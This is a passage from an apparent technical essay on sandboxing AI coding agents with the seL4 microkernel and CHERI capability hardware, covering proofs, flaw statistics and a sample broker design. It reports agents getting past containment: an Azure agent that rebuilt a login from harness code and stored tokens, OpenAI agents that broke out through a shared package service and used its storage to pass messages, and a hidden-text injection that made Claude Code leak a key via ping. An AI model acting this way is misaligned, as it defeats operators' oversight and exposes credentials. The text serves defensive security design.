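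Heiser points out that seL4 is the only verified kernel that uses capabilities, since all the others use access-control lists. This may not matter much for a hypervisor that only has to keep virtual machines apart, but it matters more when an operator wants to give an agent one narrow channel to a broker and be sure that it will never have another.

### A correct kernel under a badly designed system

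A common objection is that each part of a system can behave exactly as proved while the whole behaves badly. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, made this objection in the abstract of her keynote at the 2026 seL4 summit, writing that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

The objection is correct. For example, if an operator runs an agent and its credentials together in one Linux virtual machine on seL4, much as Anthropic once put them in one container, the agent can read and use the credentials. Every seL4 theorem still holds, because the policy allows everything the agent did.

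Mistakes can also enter when a design is turned into a running system. A system the size of Boeing's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single error among them could open a channel that isn't in the design. seL4's developers have tried to automate this step. A designer describes the components and their connections, and a tool called CAmkES generates the full list of capabilities, along with a proof that the list adds no connections. At startup, another program creates the objects on the list. The developers proved a detailed model of this program correct, but Heiser wrote in 2024 that the proofs for these tools were still incomplete.

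Even with perfect tools, someone has to choose a good design. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method works best when a system's structure is enough to guarantee the desired property, perhaps with the help of a few small trusted programs. It works less well if the structure changes while the system runs, or if security depends on large trusted components. Agents can cause both problems, because they may need new tools halfway through a task, and a broker that understands many online services could become a large trusted component.

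The kernel's structure still limits how much harm a mistake can do. In the 2024 paper, Heiser cites his group's study of known Linux flaws rated critical. The researchers judged that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29 percent of them and lowered the severity of another 55 percent to below critical. The researchers build microkernels themselves, but their reasoning is sound, as Hydra's user-level file system showed.

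Proofs also help a designer decide where to spend effort. On Linux, a flaw in an unrelated driver could make even a perfect broker fail, but on a verified seL4 configuration whose assumptions hold, an agent outside the broker can affect it only through the channels the designer provided. If the broker accepts five kinds of request, its developers can examine those five closely and perhaps prove that the broker handles them correctly.

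## How does CHERI enforce capabilities in the processor?

seL4 keeps programs in separate address spaces, but it doesn't control what a program does with its own memory. If a broker has a programming error, a hostile message can still make it overwrite its own data, and the attacker may then be able to use the broker's capabilities. CHERI works inside the address space, by having the processor check a capability at every memory access. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed it, first for MIPS processors and later for Arm and RISC-V. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, explain the basic design.

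### What a capability contains

An ordinary pointer is only a number, so a program can use any number as a pointer. On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability has 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer, plus a hidden tag bit.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Address | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | The range of memory that the program may use through this capability |
| Permissions | Whether the program may load data, store data, run code, or load and store other capabilities |
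| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed (locked against use and change), and with what label |
| Tag | Whether the capability is valid |

The processor keeps one tag for each register that can hold a capability and one for each 16-byte block of memory. The tags in memory have no addresses, so a program can't write to them. Common memory chips have no space for tags, so the Cambridge prototypes store them in a protected table that takes up less than 1 percent of memory. One bit at a higher level of this table can record that a whole region contains no capabilities, which avoids many lookups for data such as video.

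The processor allows a program to access n bytes at address a only if the capability is tagged and unsealed, has the right permission, and satisfies

lower bound ≤ a and a + n ≤ upper bound

Two rules govern how programs get capabilities. Provenance validity means that a valid capability can come only from another valid capability, through an instruction meant for that purpose. Monotonicity means that the new capability can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the old one. When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities for the whole address space. It passes narrower ones to the boot loader, which does the same for the operating system, and so on down to applications.

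### Example: a 64-byte buffer

Suppose a program requests a 64-byte buffer, and the memory allocator places it at address 4096. The allocator holds a capability for a much larger region. It derives a new capability from that one, with a lower bound of 4096, an upper bound of 4160 and permission to load and store data, and returns the new capability to the program.

1. **Permitted access.** The program reads 8 bytes at address 4136. They end at 4144, so the read succeeds.
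2. **Overrun.** The program tries to write one byte at 4160, just past the end of the buffer. Since 4160 + 1 is greater than 4160, the processor raises an exception and writes nothing.
3. **Legal narrowing.** The program wants a library function to read only the first 16 bytes. It derives a capability with bounds of 4096 and 4112 and permission to load only, and passes that to the function.
4. **Attempted widening.** The function tries to move the upper bound back to 4160. On CHERI-MIPS, this raises an exception at once. On Arm's version, the instruction finishes but clears the tag on the result, so the exception comes when the function tries to use it.
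5. **Forgery.** The function somehow knows all 128 bits of the original capability and writes them to memory as ordinary data. The processor clears the tag on that block as part of the write. The function can load the bits again, but they no longer work as a pointer.

Overwriting even one byte of a capability clears its tag. IBM's System/38 worked similarly but needed four tags for each pointer. CHERI needs only one because a valid capability must start at an address divisible by 16. The hardware writes the tag and the capability's 128 bits in a single step, so two threads can't combine the tag from one write with the data from another.

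The separate permission for loading capabilities prevents Boebert's attack. If a program's capability lets it load only data, the processor clears the tag on anything the program loads.

CHERI also prevents a form of the confused deputy problem. Suppose a program asks the kernel to copy 100 bytes into the program's 64-byte buffer. An ordinary kernel can write anywhere in the program's memory, so it would overwrite the 36 bytes after the buffer. A CHERI kernel can write through the capability that the program supplied, which stops the copy at the end of the buffer.

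### Compressed bounds

A capability with three full 64-bit addresses (the current address and two bounds) plus permissions would need 256 bits. CHERI saves space by compressing the bounds. This works because a pointer is usually inside or near its object, so the three addresses share most of their leading bits. On Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, the two bounds together need only 31 bits of their own and take the rest from the current address, according to *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* by Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues.

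The format works like floating-point numbers, which are exact for small values and rounded for large ones. For example, a format might keep only 12 binary digits of an object's size. The size of a 1,000,001-byte object takes 20 digits, so the format would drop the last 8, and both bounds would have to be multiples of 256. The smallest size that fits is 1,000,192 bytes. The allocator would have to leave the extra 191 bytes empty, because the program can reach them too.

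CHERI may not catch the first few bytes of an overrun of a large object, but the overrun can't reach another object if the allocator adds the right padding. C programs often move a pointer slightly past the end of an object without using it to access memory. CHERI allows this, but a pointer that moves too far loses its tag.

### Sealed capabilities

Under monotonicity alone, a program could never call another that has more rights than it does. CHERI therefore needs a controlled exception, which it provides through sealed capabilities. A program can store a sealed capability or pass it on, but can't change it or access memory through it. Suppose compartment A, which runs an agent's code, needs to call compartment B, which holds a password:

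1. Trusted software creates two capabilities, one for the start of a function in B and one for B's private data. It seals both with the same object type and gives them to A.
2. A calls B by using both capabilities in a special instruction.
3. The processor checks that their object types match, unseals both, and jumps to the start of B's function, which can now use B's data.

Compartment A can't read the password or jump into the middle of B's code, where it might skip a check. It also can't combine B's function with another compartment's data, because the object types wouldn't match. A simpler form, the "sentry" (short for sealed entry), contains only the code capability. Calling through either form doesn't require a switch into the kernel, whereas sending a message on seL4 does.

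To seal or unseal a capability, a program needs another capability that covers its object type, so an operating system can limit which types each program may unseal.

Compartments can still leak capabilities left in registers, as they could on the Plessey System 250. In *CHERI*, Watson, Woodruff and colleagues had the compiler clear unused registers at each crossing between compartments, and their kernel stored the return location on a stack that neither compartment could change.

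### Pure-capability and hybrid code

In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those programmers never see, such as a function's return address. In hybrid code, most pointers remain plain numbers, and only those the programmer marks become capabilities. The processor checks the plain ones against a single "default data capability", which often covers the program's entire memory.

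Hybrid code makes old programs easier to keep using, but an overrun can reach anything within the default capability. The 2025 revision of Watson, Richardson and colleagues' *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* says hybrid code provides "little or no memory protection" and generally advises against it. RISC-V International's draft CHERI standard makes hybrid mode an optional extension. The standard wasn't final in May 2026, when LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added support for draft 0.9.8.2 to a widely used compiler.

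Hybrid mode can still confine a whole program. *Enabling Security on the Edge*, a 2025 paper on a network stack divided into compartments, describes how the default data capability sets a compartment's boundary in hybrid systems, while another capability limits which code the compartment can run.

CHERI protects one object from another only if the compiler and the allocator set narrow bounds. An agent that writes its own machine code can bypass the compiler. Its code then has less protection from its own mistakes, but it is still confined to the capabilities that its compartment received.

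### Making freed memory safe

Bounds don't help when a program frees a buffer but keeps a pointer to it. If the allocator later gives the same memory to a broker for storing a password, the old pointer still has valid bounds and a valid tag, and any code that holds it can read the password.

Older capability systems could revoke access at a central table or a forwarding object. CHERI has neither, because looking up a table at every memory access would be slow, so the system has to find every copy of a capability to revoke it. Tags make this search possible by distinguishing capabilities from numbers that look like addresses.

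CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, uses a system called Cornucopia for this:

1. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts it in quarantine and marks it in a bitmap.
2. Once the quarantine is large enough, the kernel sweeps through the program's memory and registers. It clears the tag on every capability that points to quarantined memory.
3. The allocator can then reuse the memory.

The first version had to stop the whole program at the end of each sweep to catch capabilities that had moved during it. Its successor, Cornucopia Reloaded, avoids most of this pause. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the current sweep hasn't reached, the processor interrupts it, and the kernel cleans that page before the load continues.

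Both versions leave a gap between freeing and sweeping when the old pointer still works. It can't reach anyone else's data, because the memory hasn't been reallocated yet, but the program may keep using old data without detecting the mistake. Quarantined memory also can't be used for anything else.

*PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by bringing back a very small table. Each heap allocation gets an identification number, or "color", which every copy of its capability carries in the object-type field. The table has one bit for each color. When the program frees the memory, the allocator changes that bit, and all the copies stop working at once. The allocator can reuse the memory immediately, with a new color.

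PICASSO has 2²¹ (about 2 million) colors for each process. By default, it runs a sweep to recycle them only when fewer than 1 percent are left. The prototype runs on a programmable chip and in an emulator, with a modified CheriBSD. PICASSO assumes an attacker who feeds malicious input to a flawed program, who is weaker than an agent running its own code in the same process. It does not cover side channels or stale pointers to the stack.

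### Three ways to build compartments

A compartment consists of code and the capabilities it can reach, so two compartments are separate only if neither can reach the other's private memory. Developers have tried three main designs for separating them.

| Design | What it separates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Co-located processes | Unix processes that share one address space | Experimental; only in a development branch of CheriBSD |
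| Library compartments | Libraries within one process | Experimental; in CheriBSD releases since 22.12 |
| CHERIoT | Parts of the software on a microcontroller | Stable specification since November 2025 |

Co-located processes behave much like ordinary Unix processes but can exchange data faster, because the processor doesn't have to switch address spaces. They don't support `fork`, the usual Unix way to copy a running process. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI Software Compartmentalization* calls its CheriBSD compartments prototypes that are "not yet believed to provide strong containment".

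Library compartments require less change to existing programs. When a program starts, the linker gives each library capabilities only for the functions and variables that the library's file declares it needs. Small pieces of code handle each crossing between libraries. If an attacker uses a malicious picture to take over an image library, they can directly use only what that library declared. *Getting Started with CheriBSD 25.03* warns that a competent attacker will then look for flaws in those functions, which few programmers wrote with attackers in mind.

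This design assumes that the library was not malicious when it was built. CheriBSD's manual page *compartmentalization, c18n* lists the compiler and the package manager among the components users must trust. An agent that builds its own libraries or downloads packages could violate that assumption. The manual page also lists known gaps. For example, any compartment can read another's thread-local variables (data stored separately for each thread), and a library that can call `open` can open any file the process may open. CHERI controls access to memory, so ambient authority over files remains unless the kernel removes it.

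*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) found that a malicious library could escape its compartment on both systems with fairly simple attacks, though CheriBSD's existing defenses stopped some of them. The escapes used capabilities that the surrounding software had left within the library's reach and didn't break the processor's rules, so better software could prevent them. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its website on a Morello machine with a compartmentalized web server, which suggests that the compartments are reliable enough for daily use, but not that they could contain an agent.

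CHERIoT is a complete design for microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as sensors. *CHERIoT* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made compartments and protection against stale pointers part of the design from the start. All its code is pure-capability code. *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide* (Chisnall) describes a compartment as something between a library and a process. Each compartment has its own code and global data, and exports functions that other compartments can call. Threads don't belong to any compartment, and a thread moves into another compartment when it calls one of that compartment's functions.

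A small trusted program, the switcher, handles these calls. It can see the state of several threads and compartments, so an error in it could be very serious, but it is only about 300 instructions long, according to slides from Microsoft. The scheduler decides which thread runs next, so it can delay a thread, but it can't read a suspended thread's registers or stack. The memory allocator sets bounds and handles revocation. The loader has access to all memory.

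*CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds tools for checking a system's compartments before it runs, partly to catch malicious code from suppliers. *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* (Finney, 2025) reports two independent processor designs that implement the specification. CHERIoT is thus the most mature of the three, but it is designed for microcontrollers, which can't run a coding agent's Linux tools.

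### What the proofs cover

Researchers have proved that no program can forge a capability under two instruction sets, which specify what each of a processor's instructions should do. Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible programs.

*Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* (Nienhuis, 2021) analyzed the original CHERI-MIPS design, using a specification complete enough to boot an operating system. Nienhuis described every step of execution as a combination of nine basic actions, such as loading data or restricting a capability. From these he proved limits on the capabilities that arbitrary code can obtain and the memory it can overwrite. He then proved that a simple compartment stays isolated from the rest of the system.

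Morello's specification is about ten times as long as that of CHERI-MIPS. Its 62,000 lines became 210,000 in the proof checker Isabelle. Bauereiss and colleagues' central theorem resembles seL4's authority confinement. Let reach(s) be all the capabilities that running code can get in state s, whether from registers, from memory or by deriving new ones. If the code runs from state s to state s′ without passing control to another compartment or to the kernel, then

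reach(s′) ⊆ reach(s)

The team identified four properties that each instruction must have, proved that these imply the theorem for any sequence of instructions, and checked the properties for all of Morello's instructions, mostly with automatic tools. The main proof took about 24 person-months. Because the team worked while Arm was still designing the chip, they found several bugs in time for Arm to fix them.

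The theorem assumes that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed, so the kernel that controls the mapping must be trustworthy. It also assumes that nobody has attached a debugger or enabled the privileged instructions that create capabilities from nothing. It guarantees only that code can't gain capabilities on its own, so a system that gives a compartment too many capabilities at the start will still be insecure. *Morello-Cerise* goes further and proves that Morello can securely encapsulate software components, even from unknown code.

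None of this proves that a Morello chip is correct. The instruction set describes each instruction as if it ran alone and finished before the next one began. A fast processor works on many instructions at once, guesses which ones will come next, and keeps copies of memory in several caches. An error in any of these mechanisms could let a capability keep a tag it should lose, even if the specification is correct. The specification also omits timing, so the proof can't rule out timing channels. Bauereiss and colleagues expected that verifying the hardware itself would be "extremely challenging".

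Researchers have begun this work on a much simpler processor, CHERIoT-Ibex. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks security properties directly on the detailed hardware description that engineers turn into circuits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) examines whether the processor's visible behavior is correct. CHERIoT-Ibex has only three pipeline stages, so methods that work on it may not work on a server processor. Verifying the hardware description also doesn't rule out manufacturing faults or physical attacks such as Rowhammer.

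### CHERI and seL4 together

seL4's capabilities refer to kernel objects, such as endpoints and address spaces, and control what a program can reach outside its own memory. CHERI's refer to memory within an address space. With both, an operator could use seL4 to ensure that an agent's virtual machine can send messages only to a broker, and use CHERI to make it harder for a malformed message to corrupt the broker.

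CHERI could also protect each virtual machine's monitor program. The seL4 escape fixed in July 2026 required the monitor's cooperation, and a monitor written in C would be harder to take over through a memory error if it were compiled as pure-capability code. CHERI wouldn't have fixed the flaw in the kernel, though.

CHERI-seL4 is an experimental combination of CHERI and the seL4 kernel. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, released a prototype that minimally changes the kernel so it can run memory-safe C programs. These can run beside Rust programs and ordinary C programs, each in its own seL4 protection domain.

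The University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* reports that programs running directly on the seL4 kernel are protected against overruns and forged pointers, but not yet against stale pointers, and can't yet use CHERI compartments. Guest operating systems can use all of these features. In a demonstration on Morello, CHERI versions of FreeBSD and Linux ran side by side in separate virtual machines, with memory-safe monitors. That arrangement comes closest to what an agent needs because it leaves most existing C and C++ code unchanged.

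The developers of the two approaches disagree about how much CHERI adds. Almatary (2025), who has worked on CHERI, argued on the seL4 mailing list in July 2025 that formal verification can't keep up with operating systems that change every day, like Linux, so hardware has to protect that code. Heiser replied that high-assurance systems don't change so quickly and that his group is working to make verification routine. He welcomed memory safety inside address spaces but asked Almatary not to "over-claim". Almatary has the better case for agents, because agents' tools depend on Linux and nobody is close to verifying all of it. Heiser's point applies better to brokers, which can be small and change slowly.

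Combining seL4 with CHERI has one serious drawback for now, which is that seL4's proofs don't cover the modified kernel. The seL4 project also hasn't yet accepted the changes into its main version. The developers have kept the changes small, partly to make them easier to verify. Until someone verifies them, an operator has to choose between a verified kernel on an ordinary processor and an unverified one with CHERI's protection.

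## Which attacks does CHERI stop, and which does it miss?

CHERI stops nearly all attacks that read or write outside an object's bounds. With revocation, it also stops most attacks that use freed memory. The program usually crashes instead. CHERI does very little about errors in a program's logic, and nothing to stop a program from misusing rights it legitimately holds. Its value depends on how many real flaws are memory errors, which several teams have tried to count.

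### Early estimates

In the first large count, Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed on paper, class by class, how CHERI would have affected all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. It concluded that CHERI, together with other defenses, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. Arm had not yet shipped Morello, so the researchers tested CheriBSD in an emulator, where they also wrote exploits for some of the flaws that CHERI left open.

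The figure of two thirds relies on features that were unfinished at the time. Gao and Melham, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, cite the same study as finding that CHERI stops 31 percent automatically and up to 67 percent with its advanced features. *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), from Microsoft's security response center, reports that bounds checks and existing defenses would have stopped around 43 percent of the flaws. Revoking pointers to freed heap memory (memory that a program requests as it runs) would raise this to almost 70 percent, so about a quarter of the flaws depended on revocation.

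A second estimate comes from Capabilities Limited, a consultancy with close ties to Cambridge. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, reviewed past flaws in the X11 window system, the Qt toolkit, the KDE desktop and five libraries that process images, fonts and XML. They covered the five years to July 2021, and went back to 2011 for Qt because it had few recent advisories. They judged from the published descriptions of each flaw whether it would have helped to have memory protection or compartments, which they had only sketched on a whiteboard.

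| Software | Cases reviewed | Memory protection helps | Compartments help | Either helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X11 | 11 | 10 | None | 10 (91%) |
| Qt | 11 | 4 | 6 | 9 (82%) |
| KDE | 28 | 4 | 12 | 12 (43%) |
| Libraries | 22 | 8 | 22 | 22 (100%) |

In total, CHERI would have helped in 53 of the 72 cases, or about 74 percent. But memory protection accounts for at most 26 of those 53 (36 percent of all cases), and the rest depend on compartments that nobody had built. The results vary so much because X11 is old C code with many buffer overruns, while most of KDE's flaws were design mistakes, such as a mail program that sent messages unencrypted.

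The study's method also favored CHERI. It assumed that revocation worked, and it counted a flaw as mitigated if an attack that would otherwise take over a program only crashed it. All three authors had worked on CHERI, but they were open about these choices and recommended a stricter study in which people try to break in.

### Flaws in kernels

An agent trying to escape would attack the kernel, so evidence from desktop programs tells us little about containment. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 439 published flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people checking each one. CHERI would block 61 percent of them with revocation and 35 percent without it.

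The lower number applies to CheriBSD today, because its kernel doesn't yet revoke its own pointers. Kernels allocate and free memory very often (Linux does so for every network packet), and Li and colleagues say it isn't clear that revocation can be made practical there.

The flaws that CHERI blocks fall into three groups. In 94 cases the kernel accessed memory outside an object, and in 113 it used freed memory, which CHERI stops only with revocation. In the other 60 it followed an invalid pointer. This last group probably shouldn't count for much, because the most common invalid pointer is address zero, and an ordinary kernel usually crashes when it follows a pointer to address zero, just as a CHERI kernel would. If we leave out all 60, CHERI blocks 47 percent of the flaws with revocation and 21 percent without.

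However, many of the 172 flaws that CHERI misses wouldn't help an agent escape. With 62 of them, an attacker could exhaust the machine's resources, hang it or crash it, but not take it over. The 36 access-control errors are more worrying. In these, the kernel allows something its rules should forbid, for example because a programmer forgot to check a permission. An agent could exploit such an error without corrupting memory.

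These percentages also describe flaws that people found when memory errors were a rewarding target. An agent facing a CHERI kernel would presumably look for other kinds of flaws, and it needs only one to escape. Blocking 61 percent of known flaws therefore doesn't mean 61 percent fewer escapes.

UKRI (2025), the UK public research funder that paid for much of CHERI's development, reports a much higher figure. It says that recompiling millions of lines of older code showed CHERI could have prevented 100 percent of the memory-safety vulnerabilities already identified in that code. This may be true of that code, but it doesn't hold in general. CHERI failed to stop 31 kernel flaws in which code used memory before setting its contents and 14 in which code freed the same memory twice, both of which are usually considered memory-safety errors.

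### A flaw that a language model found

In spring 2026 a language model found a serious memory error in the FreeBSD kernel that a remote attacker could use to take control of the machine. CheriBSD contains the same code, so the CHERI group at Cambridge could test CHERI against a real attack. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that one of the group's researchers reproduced the first step of the attack. The processor detected the out-of-bounds write and stopped it before it could corrupt memory, and the kernel then crashed.

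CHERI thus prevented the takeover but not the interruption. Davis rates this as lowering the severity from critical to high, and suggests that compartments might one day let the affected component fail without crashing the kernel. The researcher tested only the first step of the attack, but that is enough because the rest depends on it.

For an operator containing an agent, a crash is far better than an escape. The crash ends the agent's session and may alert someone. But if several customers share the machine, they all lose their work. An agent that knows the flaw can also crash the machine again after every restart until someone installs a fix.

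### What happens to each kind of flaw

| Flaw or attack | What CHERI does | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | Prevents the access | Crash |
| Use after free, on the heap | Prevents access to reused memory, if revocation is on | Crash |
| Use after free, on the stack | Leaves it alone | Attack may succeed, but is harder |
| Type confusion | Stops forged pointers; otherwise leaves it alone | Crash, or a harder attack |
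| Logic error | Leaves it alone | Attack succeeds |
| Misuse of a permitted system call | Leaves it alone | Kernel carries out the call |
| Speculative execution | Depends on the processor's design | Secrets may leak |

Li and colleagues found places where CheriBSD's kernel creates capabilities that are much too wide, including some that cover all physical memory. An attacker who reached one of these through a logic error could get around the bounds protection.

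Functions constantly reuse the stack, the memory that holds their temporary data. CheriBSD does not quarantine this memory, so a pointer that outlives its function still works, which leaves a gap in protection.

Type confusion means that a program treats one kind of object as another. If it treats a plain number as a pointer, the number has no valid tag and the program crashes. If it mistakes one valid object for another, the capability is still valid, so the processor allows the access, which may let an attacker call the wrong function. Joly and Amar (2021), in a talk also called *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, list type confusion and uninitialized memory among the flaws that attackers can still exploit on CHERI, but they consider such exploits significantly harder to write. On an ordinary machine, attackers work hard to learn where things are in memory so that they can forge pointers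 to them, but on CHERI an address alone isn't enough to forge a pointer.

CHERI does not stop logic errors or harmful system calls, because neither involves an invalid memory access. The kernel must still limit what a program may do with files.

Speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early, creates a different kind of problem. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the caches that another program may detect by timing its own memory accesses. Attacks that exploit these traces still work on ordinary processors. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports a new one from September.

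A chip could follow CHERI's rules exactly and still ignore a capability's bounds while speculatively executing instructions. The CHERI team has treated this as a separate research problem. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI Publications* lists notes on such attacks from 2018, a test suite from 2021, and papers on safe speculation from 2023 and 2024. An operator who wants to keep an agent from reading secrets on the same chip therefore also has to know how that particular processor speculates.

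CHERI also depends on the hardware working correctly. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) uses an emulator to test what happens when it doesn't. The paper points out that single-bit faults also occur by accident, and an agent might be able to cause some through Rowhammer.

### Code that is hostile from the start

Most of this evidence concerns an honest program that receives malicious input. An agent can write the program itself, so compartments have to hold against hostile code. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* traced the compartment escapes on both systems to faults in the operating systems, compilers and linkers rather than in the hardware. It recommends several repairs:

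- Give each compartment its own stack. CheriBSD's library compartments already do this, and it completely stopped one of the attacks.
- Revoke pointers to freed memory, as CheriBSD can also do.
- Seal the linker's internal records before giving a library any reference to them.
- Clear memory when a program frees it, or use separate allocators for trusted and untrusted code. Either would cost some performance.
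- Seal valuable data, such as a private key, so that a leaked capability to it is useless. This works only if the hostile code can't find the capability that unseals it.

These changes fix only the leaks that four researchers found. When compartments share an address space, a single leaked capability can give access to almost all of it, whereas separate processes share only what the kernel connects. The researchers also did not analyze attacks through direct system calls or attacks on the kernel, both of which an agent could try. Until stronger tests exist, it seems unwise to make a CheriBSD compartment the only barrier around an agent's code. CHERI's memory protection is better established, and an operator can already use it to protect the kernel and the brokers outside that barrier.

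### Rust and memory tagging

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Li and colleagues compared it with CHERI on 234 Linux flaws, mostly in device drivers, taken from an earlier study of Rust. Rust would have prevented 84 percent of them. CHERI would have blocked 70 percent with revocation and 38 percent without it.

Rust prevents some errors that CHERI can't detect, such as freeing memory twice and many mistakes in coordinating threads. It can also reject a mistake before the program runs, whereas CHERI stops the program only when the bad access happens. However, using Rust means rewriting existing software, while most C code needs only small changes for CHERI. This is why CHERI's designers, among them Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), argue that it "may offer the fastest path to widely deployed memory safety".

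Kernel code in Rust needs some "unsafe" sections that the compiler doesn't fully check, and an error in one of them can expose all of the kernel's memory. On CHERI, the same error could reach only memory within the pointer's bounds. CHERI would also have blocked six memory errors in the sample that Rust would have missed.

Language-level protections such as Rust's don't restrict machine code that an agent produces itself, but a CHERI processor checks that code like any other. Rust is still a good choice for a new broker, which developers could also compile for CHERI.

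Arm's Memory Tagging Extension is less ambitious than CHERI and already available in some phones. It gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 labels and stores a matching label in unused bits of the pointer. (Arm calls these labels tags, but they are unrelated to CHERI's validity bit.) At each access, the processor compares the two labels and can stop the program if they differ. This catches many overruns and uses of freed memory without making pointers larger, but a stray pointer that lands on a random block has about a one in 16 chance of matching its label.

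Those odds help against an attacker who gets one attempt at an honest program, but less against an agent that can keep trying. The labels protect even less against an agent's own machine code, because a labeled pointer is still an ordinary number and the code can change the label until it matches. Memory tagging can therefore make a broker harder to exploit, but it can't separate hostile code from other code in the same address space.

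## What would an agent sandbox built on these layers look like?

The illustrative design below combines documented mechanisms from existing systems, but no well-known system has all of them. In this example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a date-handling bug in a program whose code is in one repository (a folder of source files with their history). The example assumes a 64-bit Arm processor because seL4's proofs cover virtual machines on that architecture.

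### The parts and their rights

The agent's commands run in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest. The harness runs outside the guest, in a separate domain (an address space with its own capabilities). Microsoft learned the need for this separation from an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In the test, described in an August 2026 post, the agent's GitHub token expired with no attacker involved. The agent could read the harness's source code, so it rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. Microsoft has since moved the agent's commands into a microVM and kept the harness out of it.

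For the date fault, the capabilities might look like this:

| Resource | Holder | Rights | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Guest | Read and write files in a working copy; submit a patch | No access to the original or its login key |
| Scratch space | Guest | Read and write | 20 GB, deleted at the end |
| Test runner | Guest | Submit a snapshot of the code; read the results | 50 runs |
| Package broker | Guest | Request a package by name and version | Approved packages only; no uploads |
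| Model connection | Harness | Send text; receive replies | One model, a fixed budget, no access to the key |

Linux has no support for seL4 capabilities, so the guest's monitor program holds them. Linux has access to a few virtual devices, and the monitor turns Linux's use of them into messages to the brokers.

The test runner is a second virtual machine. A test suite runs downloaded packages, any of which could be malicious, so it's safer to run them away from the working copy. The runner also keeps the agent from editing a test report after it's written. The report can still be wrong, because the submitted code runs inside the runner and could make a failing test appear to pass.

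### What the brokers must refuse

The package broker needs the most care, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by Christodorescu and colleagues, explains that the agents' sandboxes blocked direct connections but let them use a shared package service. That service could make other internet requests on their behalf. Agents in different sandboxes could also write to its storage, which they used to exchange messages. The package broker in this design therefore accepts only a name and a version from an approved list, never a web address, and stores nothing that a guest can write.

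An agent can leak a secret through the name of a package it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an attacker used hidden text in a code file to make Claude Code read a secret key and send it out with `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. `ping` looks up the other computer's name on the internet, and the agent put the key in that name. Claude Code allowed the command without asking the user. A package broker that passed every request to a public registry would allow the same kind of leak. The operator can prevent this by copying the approved packages to a local server in advance, so that nobody outside sees the agent's requests.

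*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that this problem is general. A monitor that checks only permissions, and not the content or quantity of data, can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible from outside. The local package server is no longer visible from outside, but the model connection still is, at least to the company that runs the model.

For services that require a login, the brokers could copy Microsoft's method. Ordinary tools such as `git` ask for a credential in the usual way but receive a meaningless handle. When a tool sends a request with that handle, a proxy outside the microVM checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, matches the destination and operation, and hasn't been used before. The proxy then replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. A handle for one repository doesn't work for another. Microsoft's documentation is unclear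 about whether tools receive tokens, since one passage says the tool process does and another says tool code never handles them.

### From start to finish

The task goes through six steps. A small trusted program, the launcher, manages them.

1. The launcher has a region of untyped memory for this task. From it, the launcher creates the guest's address space and virtual processor, and the monitor program.
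2. The launcher opens a session with each broker and receives a capability for it. Miemietz, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *MettEagle*, describe how this works on L4Re, another capability-based microkernel. Each service has one entry point for opening sessions, which only the launcher can use. It has another for each session, which accepts only everyday requests such as sending data. A sandboxed program therefore can't open a new session with wider limits. On seL4, the launcher can also mark each capability with a number, called a badge. The kernel attaches the badge to every message, so a broker knows which session's limits to apply, and one guest can't pose as another.
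3. The launcher gives these capabilities to the monitor, which starts Linux. The guest has no network card, real or virtual.
4. The harness sends the user's request to the model and passes the model's commands to the guest. The agent reproduces the fault, requests a newer date library from the package broker, edits two files and submits a snapshot to the test runner.
5. The model asks for a sub-agent to check whether other code depends on the old behavior. The launcher starts another guest with a read-only session on the working copy. The sub-agent's harness gets a tenth of the remaining model budget. The sub-agent can't install packages or submit a patch. It needs its own guest because, as a process in the first one, it would have only Linux between it and the parent's rights.
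6. The tests pass, and the agent submits a patch for the user to review. The launcher then revokes everything it created for the task, including the sub-agent's guest, and gets the memory back.

In step 5, the launcher has to ensure that a sub-agent never gets a right its parent lacks. The kernel enforces this for memory and messages, because a copied capability can have fewer rights than the original but never more. For budgets and package lists, the launcher and the broker have to check that the sub-agent's don't exceed its parent's.

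Revoking a capability doesn't bring back data that has already left the machine. The model's provider still has the text of every prompt, including any source code in it.

### If the guest's kernel falls

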